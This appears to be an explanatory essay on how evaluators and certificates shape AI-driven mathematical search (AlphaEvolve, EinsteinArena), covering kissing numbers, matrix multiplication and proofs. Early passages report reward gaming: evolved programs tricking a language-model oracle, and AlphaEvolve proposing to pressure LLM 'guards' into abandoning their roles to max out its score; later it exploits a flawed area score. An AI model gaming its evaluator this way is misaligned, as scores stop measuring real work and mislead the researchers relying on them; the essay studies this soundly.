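The check correctly measured how far the final guess was from the hidden function throughout, and the programs that tricked the oracle did return the right function. But the score was meant to reflect skill at working out a function from clues, and those programs no longer needed that skill.

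The researchers then restricted the oracle to "yes" or "no" and treated any other reply as "yes", so each reply could carry at most one bit of information. Twenty yes-or-no questions use 200 units and can distinguish at most 2²⁰ (about a million) functions, whereas a single free-form reply could contain the whole formula for 10 units. Even with this restriction, the cheap model often got harder questions wrong. If an oracle gives the wrong answer at random one time in five, each reply carries at most 0.28 bits, so a program needs about 3.6 times as many questions. The evolved programs still beat programs without access to language models, but they were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

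The second game was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors, which hid $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and one told the truth only when asked about a particular door. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the program's average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

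Opening a door at random wins $70 on average. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards follow their rules. The strategy averaged only $83, because the models playing the guards couldn't reliably handle its convoluted questions. If its mistakes led to the other two doors equally often, it found the $110 about 55% of the time.

Clearer wording raised average winnings to $94. AlphaEvolve's written reasoning had already described the guards as the bottleneck, and it now included a proposal to manipulate the models instead of following the puzzle's rules. Later programs pressured the guards to abandon their assigned roles, and average winnings rose to $96, $98, $103 and finally $110.

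The score undervalued a perfect strategy by $27, then gave full marks to one that a guard who really followed the rules could defeat by lying. If ordinary code had played the guards, the honest strategy would have scored $110 immediately and manipulation would have gained nothing. But that would have been a different experiment, because the researchers wanted questions in English. In the cap set problem, ordinary code checks the result, so a program can't raise its score through persuasion.

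A language model can also write an evaluator without taking part in running it. Candidates then can't manipulate the model, but the code may overlook some requirements. In *VeriEvolve*, Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026) had language models write evaluators for 30 file-management tasks, along with 141 test cases. The evaluators agreed with the benchmark's independent verifier on all 141 test cases, but on only 113 of 122 results that AI agents produced later.

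Six of the nine disagreements were correct results that the evaluators rejected, and three were wrong results that they accepted. Searching with the evaluators still helped the weaker agent, which succeeded on 18 tasks instead of 6. Li and colleagues needed the independent verifier to find the three wrong results, and then revised the evaluators to reject them.

### What a record is worth

Even an exact score can be a proxy. A valid record proves that an object with that score exists, but people also cite records as evidence that a search method is unusually good or that the result is important to mathematics.

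Gideoni and colleagues tested the claim about search methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. They compared ShinkaEvolve with the same two simple methods as in circle packing, independent sampling and sampling in rounds, again spending $20 on each. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. Sampling in rounds also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget.

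The simple methods did far worse than AlphaEvolve on the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping. AlphaEvolve fit 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, while both simple methods fit 438. But ShinkaEvolve fit only 402, so the evolutionary method didn't help here on a small budget.

Novikov and colleagues tested the value of evolution within AlphaEvolve by always giving the model the same starting program. Results became significantly worse on both kissing numbers and matrix multiplication, which suggests that building on earlier programs matters for some hard problems. The test doesn't show that AlphaEvolve's more elaborate way of choosing those programs is necessary, since the method that samples in rounds also builds on earlier programs.

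How people set up a problem can matter more than which method they use. On the problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that it covered more functions and was easier to optimise. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Hints in the prompt also made a difference, as ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with expert advice but in only one of three with minimal advice. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve once on each of the nine problems in the main comparison, so some individual results could easily change.

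Pelleriti and colleagues found that the most common kind of edit within a run was adjusting numerical constants, and that about 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same program's ancestry. Structural changes to the algorithm were rarer but more likely to raise the score. The researchers also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their constants with a standard optimiser, using only 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the entire run. On one geometry problem, the best score in the full run was 0.521, and the tuned program scored 0.886. These runs had only 100 steps and didn't use AlphaEvolve, so the proportions may differ in longer searches.

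None of this makes a record false. Whether the 593 spheres fit doesn't depend on how much of the search was wasted. Gideoni and colleagues similarly argue that a discovery can be valuable without showing that the method behind it is good.

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), the computer scientist Ernest Davis was impressed by the practical results, including the 0.7% of computing resources recovered, but doubted the importance of the mathematical results. In 11 dimensions, the previous record for the kissing problem was 592 spheres, and the proven upper limit is 868. AlphaEvolve's one additional sphere closes 1/276 of that gap, or about 0.36%. Davis contrasted this with a paper by Mikhail Ganzhinov, in which the record of 592 came from a broader study of geometric symmetry.

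Davis was also sceptical about AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best. The method uses complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers, so for matrices of real numbers it could need anywhere from 50 to 144. The count of 48 is exact, but for many users it is a poor proxy for the amount of work.

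Davis, who is not a mathematician, wanted to hear from experts before reaching a firm judgement. Davis also asked for the problems on which AlphaEvolve had failed to improve the record, and for the human effort and computing power behind each result. Five months later, Georgiev and colleagues answered part of the request by reporting all 67 problems they had tried, including the failures. Their account supports some of the criticism. They say AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach but that nobody had spent the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool where progress requires deep new insights. They also found that experts in a field got much better results from it than other users.

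Their reply to the doubts about importance is that some of the constructions led to further mathematics. One example concerns Nikodym sets, sets of points in a finite space such that every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Mathematicians want to know how small these sets can be. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a promising construction built from complicated surfaces. The researchers replaced these with simpler surfaces, added ideas from probability, and obtained smaller sets than anyone had found before. In a space of dimension d ≥ 3 with p points on each line, the new sets have at most

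$$p^d - \left(\frac{d-2}{\ln 2} + 1 + o(1)\right)p^{d-1}\ln p$$

points, where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as p grows. In three dimensions, this leaves out about 2.44 p² ln p of the p³ points. Terence Tao wrote a separate paper with the proof. AlphaEvolve's own construction was worse than the final one, so its score understated how useful it was.

Tao based another paper on AlphaEvolve's constructions for the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture. The programs that produced them were hard to interpret, but the constructions could still be studied. AlphaEvolve also found a general construction for Kakeya sets in finite spaces, and two other AI systems then produced a proof and a version of the proof that Lean could check.

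## From a good score to a proof

An exact check is the safest evaluator, but it is often too slow or too strict to guide a search. Mathematicians therefore work in two stages. They first search with a fast score that may be slightly wrong, then turn the best candidate into a certificate, which is data that lets anyone confirm the result exactly without trusting the search. If they announce only what they can certify, an error in the fast score can waste time or hide a discovery, but it can't lead them to announce a false result.

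### From 592 spheres to 593

AlphaEvolve's record for the kissing problem in 11 dimensions came about in this way. Georgiev and colleagues describe the score. Each program placed a fixed number of spheres of radius 1 with their centres at distance 2 from the origin, so that every sphere touched the central one. Two spheres overlap if the distance d between their centres is less than 2, and the penalty for the pair is then 2 − d. The loss is the sum of these penalties:

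$$L = \sum_{i<j} \max(0,\; 2 - d_{ij}).$$

A loss of exactly zero means that the spheres fit. But a search using floating-point numbers can often reach only a tiny positive loss, which doesn't prove that they fit. In the plane, it would be hard to mistake seven circles for a fit, because only six fit around a central one and the loss for seven can't go below about 1.85. In 11 dimensions, nobody knows the smallest possible loss when there are too many spheres to fit. It must be above zero, but it could be very small.

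Georgiev and colleagues found that a loss below about 10⁻²⁰ was small enough for simple mathematics to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. This step uses a lemma from the white paper by Novikov and colleagues, which applies to a set of points that excludes the origin. If the smallest distance between any two points is at least as large as the greatest distance of any point from the origin, then spheres placed in the directions of those points form a valid kissing arrangement.

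The proof uses the triangle formed by the origin and two of the points, x and y. The side from x to y is at least as long as the other two, so the angle opposite it, at the origin, is at least 60°. In symbols,

$$2\,x\cdot y = |x|^2+|y|^2-|x-y|^2 \le \min(|x|^2,|y|^2) \le |x|\,|y|,$$

so the cosine of the angle is at most 1/2. Two centres at distance 2 from the origin and at least 60° apart are at least 2 apart, so their spheres don't overlap.

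The lemma doesn't require the points to be equally far from the origin, so they can have whole-number coordinates. Their squared lengths and distances are then whole numbers too, and a program can compare them without square roots or rounding. AlphaEvolve found 593 such points in 11 dimensions, which gives 593 × 592 / 2 = 175,528 pairs to check.

An approximate arrangement is easy to convert to whole-number points if the spheres have a little room to spare. Suppose the directions, written as points at distance 1 from the origin, are all at least 1 + δ apart. We can multiply every coordinate by a large number N and round to the nearest integer. In 11 dimensions, rounding moves a point by at most √11/2, or about 1.66. The greatest length is then at most N + 1.66 and the smallest distance between points is at least N(1 + δ) − 3.32, so the lemma applies once N is at least 5/δ.

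Rounding is harder when spheres touch with no room to spare, as the six circles in the plane do. Their directions must be exactly 60° apart, but no equilateral triangle in the plane has all its corners at whole-number coordinates, so the lemma can't certify the arrangement in ordinary coordinates. The lemma does work if we draw the same hexagon on a tilted plane in three dimensions, using (1, −1, 0) and the five other orderings of those numbers. All six points have length √2, and neighbouring points are √2 apart.

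### From 593 to 604

AI agents have since raised the record in 11 dimensions to 604. They did so on EinsteinArena, a public platform where agents submit solutions to open problems and build on one another's work. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries*.

The agents were first trying to fit 594 spheres. According to Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026), one agent's result improved suddenly on 8 April 2026, but its spheres still overlapped slightly. Ordinary floating-point numbers were too coarse to measure the overlaps, so the platform's team had to improve the verifier overnight. For problems like this one, the verifiers now calculate with 30 to 80 significant digits and use exact arithmetic for whole-number submissions.

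Another agent then replaced the score with a sum of squares that was easier to minimise, and cut the loss from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. This still wasn't a proof, but the agent noticed that most of the inner products, which measure the angles between the spheres' directions, were close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1. Rounding them gave an exact arrangement that the verifier could certify.

The same technique worked for up to 600 spheres. The arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres all shared a core of 496 vectors, which led an agent to try a wider class of algebraic constructions. These gave an arrangement of 604. The very small loss was useful mainly because it revealed an exact structure.

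In September 2026, *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) both still gave 604 as the record. This is only a lower bound, and Ganzhinov, who set the earlier record of 592, had already called the bound in this dimension weak and predicted that it would go well beyond 600, in an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, *Researcher cracks new 'kissing number' bounds*.

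### Forty-eight multiplications

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices A and B in the usual way takes 64 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48. Such a method has R steps. Step r multiplies a combination of the entries of A by a combination of the entries of B, and each entry of the answer is a combination of the R products. The method is therefore a list of coefficients: u for the entries of A, v for those of B and w for those of the answer.

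The method is correct for all matrices if and only if

$$\sum_{r=1}^{R} u_{ra}\, v_{rb}\, w_{rc} = T_{abc}$$

for every choice of positions a in A, b in B and c in the answer. T is 1 if the product of those two entries belongs in that position of the answer, and 0 otherwise. Each matrix has 16 positions, so there are 16³ = 4,096 equations, of which 64 have a 1 on the right.

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that adjusts the coefficients gradually to reduce the total error in these equations. Here a small error can be seriously misleading, because some calculations have approximate methods that use fewer multiplications than any exact method. Suppose we want both a₀b₀ and a₀b₁ + a₁b₀. Any exact method needs three multiplications. But with only two, P = a₀b₀ and Q = (a₀ + εa₁)(b₀ + εb₁), we can calculate

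$$\frac{Q-P}{\varepsilon} = a_0b_1 + a_1b_0 + \varepsilon\, a_1b_1.$$

The error shrinks towards zero as ε does, so a search could reduce it forever without coming closer to an exact method with two multiplications.

To rule this out, Novikov and colleagues' evaluator rounds every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer before scoring the method. The coefficients in AlphaEvolve's 48-step method are complex, so the rounding applies to their real and imaginary parts. Doubling all the coefficients makes every part a whole number, and each of the 4,096 sums has to equal exactly 8 or exactly 0. If they all do, the method works for every pair of matrices, so this check needs no test matrices, unlike the checks on evolved GPU kernels.

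Because the final check was strict, the search could use scores that would be useless as evidence. AlphaEvolve's program added random noise to its target, randomly replaced some of the coefficients, and penalised coefficients that were large or far from half-integers. None of this could make a wrong method pass the final check. Novikov and colleagues tried 54 combinations of matrix sizes and got exact methods for all of them. These methods beat the best known result in 14 cases, matched it in 38 and fell short in 2.

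An identity also has to hold in the right number system. An earlier AI system found a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but it works only when 1 + 1 = 0. A check that used arithmetic modulo 2 would accept this method, even though it gives wrong answers for ordinary numbers.

AlphaEvolve's method used complex-number coefficients, which was one reason Davis doubted its usefulness. Later in 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed the method into one with only rational coefficients, so 48 multiplications are also enough for matrices of real numbers. They could do this because they started from an exact identity, whereas transforming an approximate method would have given another approximate method.

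### Candidates that still need a proof

Some of AlphaEvolve's finds stopped at the first stage. One concerns how many infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. Two such cylinders touch if the shortest distance between their axes is exactly 2, so Georgiev and colleagues scored arrangements by adding up (2 − distance)² over all pairs.

With seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve reached a loss of about 10⁻²³ in two hours. Because the loss is a sum of squares, a single distance could still be wrong by about 3 × 10⁻¹². Mathematicians had already proved that seven cylinders can all touch, using about four months of computing for one solution and one month for another. AlphaEvolve's candidate would need a similar proof. With eight cylinders, the loss never fell below 0.003, which suggests that eight cannot all touch but doesn't prove it.

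The search could have gamed this score with nearly parallel cylinders. The usual formula for the distance between two lines divides by the sine of the angle between them. If the lines are almost parallel, it divides one tiny number by another, and rounding errors can produce almost any answer. The evaluator guarded against this by requiring all the contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100, because nearly parallel lines usually come closest very far away. Seen from above, two axes that start 4 units apart and converge at an angle of a millionth of a radian don't cross for another 4 million units.

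AlphaEvolve's candidate spherical designs had 198, 200, 202 and 204 points for degree 19, and 234 and 236 for degree 21. The evaluator allowed an error of up to 10⁻⁸, measured as a sum of squares, so each sum over the points could be off by as much as 10⁻⁴. For 200 points, the average could then be off by up to 5 × 10⁻⁷, far more than floating-point rounding alone would explain.

A computer-assisted proof could finish these cases by showing that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. Interval arithmetic alone usually can't confirm exact equality, so the standard approach combines it with a fixed-point theorem. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map that sends every point of a box to a point in the same box leaves at least one point unmoved. The proof uses a map whose fixed points all solve the equations.

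Take the equation x² = 2, with 1.414 as the approximate solution. The map

$$T(x) = x - \frac{x^2-2}{2.828}$$

leaves x unchanged exactly when x² = 2. It sends 1.414 to about 1.41421. Between 1.41 and 1.42, the slope of T is never more than 0.0043 in either direction, and no point is more than 0.006 from 1.414. All the outputs therefore lie between 1.4141 and 1.4143, well inside the starting range, so the range must contain an exact solution. A program can confirm each of these bounds with interval arithmetic.

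The method can also distinguish a near miss from an exact solution. At x = 0, the left side of x² + 10⁻¹² = 0 is only 10⁻¹² away from zero, but the equation has no real solution. The proof fails there because it requires dividing by the slope of x², which is zero at that point.

With many unknowns, an approximate inverse matrix replaces the division by 2.828. The method needs at least as many unknowns as equations. Seven cylinders have 22 adjustable numbers, not counting movements of the whole arrangement, and 21 pairs that have to touch, so a proof can fix one number and solve for the other 21. Eight cylinders have 26 adjustable numbers and 28 pairs, so the method doesn't apply directly.

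Spherical designs need more care because a design of degree 21 has to satisfy 483 equations, but 234 points on a sphere have only 465 adjustable numbers. If the points come in opposite pairs, more than half of the equations hold automatically, which leaves 230 equations in 231 adjustable numbers. All the sizes AlphaEvolve found are even, which fits this pattern. A proof would have to build in the symmetry from the start. Georgiev and colleagues suggest a fixed-point proof using an existing software library for interval arithmetic.

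Interval arithmetic alone is enough when every remaining condition holds with some margin. Yang and colleagues used it for their new kissing record in 25 dimensions, 197,580, which beats the previous record by one. They moved a layer of 552 points to make room for one more. After the move, the inequalities that still needed checking held with a margin rather than with equality, so interval arithmetic could confirm them.

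### Proofs that cover every prime

A certificate for one object doesn't prove a claim about infinitely many cases. For example, AlphaEvolve's programs for Kakeya sets had to work for every suitable prime p, but the evaluator could test only some of these primes. Georgiev and colleagues dealt with this by combining three AI systems.

In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found several promising constructions. The researchers then asked Deep Think, a Google DeepMind reasoning system, to derive a formula for the size of each set and prove it. One construction, for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, has

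$$\tfrac14 p^3 + \tfrac78 p^2 - \tfrac18$$

points. The researchers compared such formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. For p = 5 the formula gives 53 points out of 125, and listing the points gives the same number: 36 with first coordinate nonzero and 17 with first coordinate zero.

This agreement made the researchers more confident in Deep Think's proof, but it couldn't establish the formula for every prime. Agreement at four primes would have been enough if they had known that the size was a cubic polynomial in p. For full certainty, they had AlphaProof turn one of the proofs into a Lean proof. This was possible only because the argument was fairly elementary and Lean's mathematical library already contained everything the proof needed.

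The pipeline didn't extend to four dimensions. Deep Think's proof there involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. It also gave the size only approximately, as

$$\tfrac18 p^4 + \tfrac{19}{32}p^3 + \tfrac{11}{16}p^2 + O(p^{3/2}),$$

where the last term stands for an error of at most some constant times p^(3/2). Without an exact formula, the researchers had nothing to compare with the computed sizes, so they checked the proof by hand. They did the same in five dimensions. The new sets are smaller than earlier ones only in the lower-order terms, and in four dimensions AlphaEvolve's set matches a known construction outside one three-dimensional subspace.

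Automatic checking first fell short on the harder cases. The search could handle four and five dimensions using the same kind of score as before, but experts had to spend time confirming the results.

### Evolving the check itself

Checking candidates is sometimes the slow part of a search. In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) used AlphaEvolve to improve results about the difficulty of approximation, and AlphaEvolve also rewrote the code that checked its candidates.

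One of their problems, MAX-4-CUT, asks how to split the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between different groups. Finding the best split is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect an efficient method for it to exist. They ask instead how close to the best split an efficient method can be guaranteed to get. They answer this with "gadgets", small networks that translate pieces of a problem already known to be hard into pieces of MAX-4-CUT. An existing theorem turns any valid gadget into a statement about networks of every size, so people only have to check the gadget.

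AlphaEvolve found a gadget with 19 nodes, in which some connections have up to 1,429 times the weight of others. The gadget yields a proof that guaranteeing even 98.7% of the best possible value is NP-hard. The previous figure was 98.83%.

There are 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, ways to divide 19 nodes into four groups, so checking gadgets by brute force is slow. AlphaEvolve made the checking 10,000 times as fast, partly by using branch and bound, which rules out many possibilities at once by proving that none of them can affect the answer. The researchers then confirmed the final gadgets with the original brute-force code.

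That last step is necessary because the search also produced the faster checker. A version that wrongly skips some of the divisions will run even faster, so selection for speed will favour it. This checker may agree with the slow one on every test gadget and still be wrong about others. A search that uses it will then tend to find those other gadgets, because they can score better than any valid one. A human-written shortcut could contain the same mistake, but nobody would have selected it from many alternatives for being fast.

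Confirming the winner takes little computing time. Suppose the fast check takes one second and the slow one takes 10,000 seconds. A search through a million gadgets would take about 12 days of computing with the fast check and 317 years with the slow one. Running the slow check once, on the winner of the fast search, would add just under three hours.

The same researchers also used AlphaEvolve to look for Ramanujan graphs with unusually large cuts. Ramanujan graphs are highly regular networks that resemble random ones. Earlier computer searches had found suitable graphs with up to 10 nodes, and AlphaEvolve found some with up to 163. These graphs, together with new algorithms that people devised without AI, nearly settled how hard it is to certify certain properties of random networks. The upper and lower bounds agree to within the third decimal place.

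### What a certificate can't repair

A certificate confirms only the encoded claim, so it can't reveal a mistake in the encoding. In one problem Georgiev and colleagues studied, every object was valid but the score was not. They wanted to find the smallest possible proportion of triangles in a network for each proportion of connections. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and scored the networks by the area underneath, with a smaller area being better.

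AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the area under the true curve, which is already known. The curve consists of arcs that bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on the same arc passes below the arc, through combinations that no network can achieve. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much area as possible, and certifying all 100 networks would not have revealed the problem.

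The curve never falls and its slope never exceeds 3, and the researchers used these two facts to fix the score. From each point they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, both on or above the curve. The area under the lowest of these lines can't be less than the true area. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

A certificate also cannot recover effort that the search has already spent on false candidates. On EinsteinArena, several agents spent a long time making small improvements to an arrangement of spheres whose loss was stuck near 0.156. The valid arrangement came from a different starting point. The waste can be worse with a leaky evaluator in search mode, because every later program may build on an invalid construction that no valid one can outscore. The final check will reject that construction, and the search may not have kept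 any others worth certifying.

Worst-case scoring during the search avoids much of this waste. Another option is to run the slow check occasionally on the leading candidate and remove that candidate if it fails. If the slow check takes as much compute as 10,000 fast ones, running it after every 100,000 candidates adds 10% to the compute used for checking.
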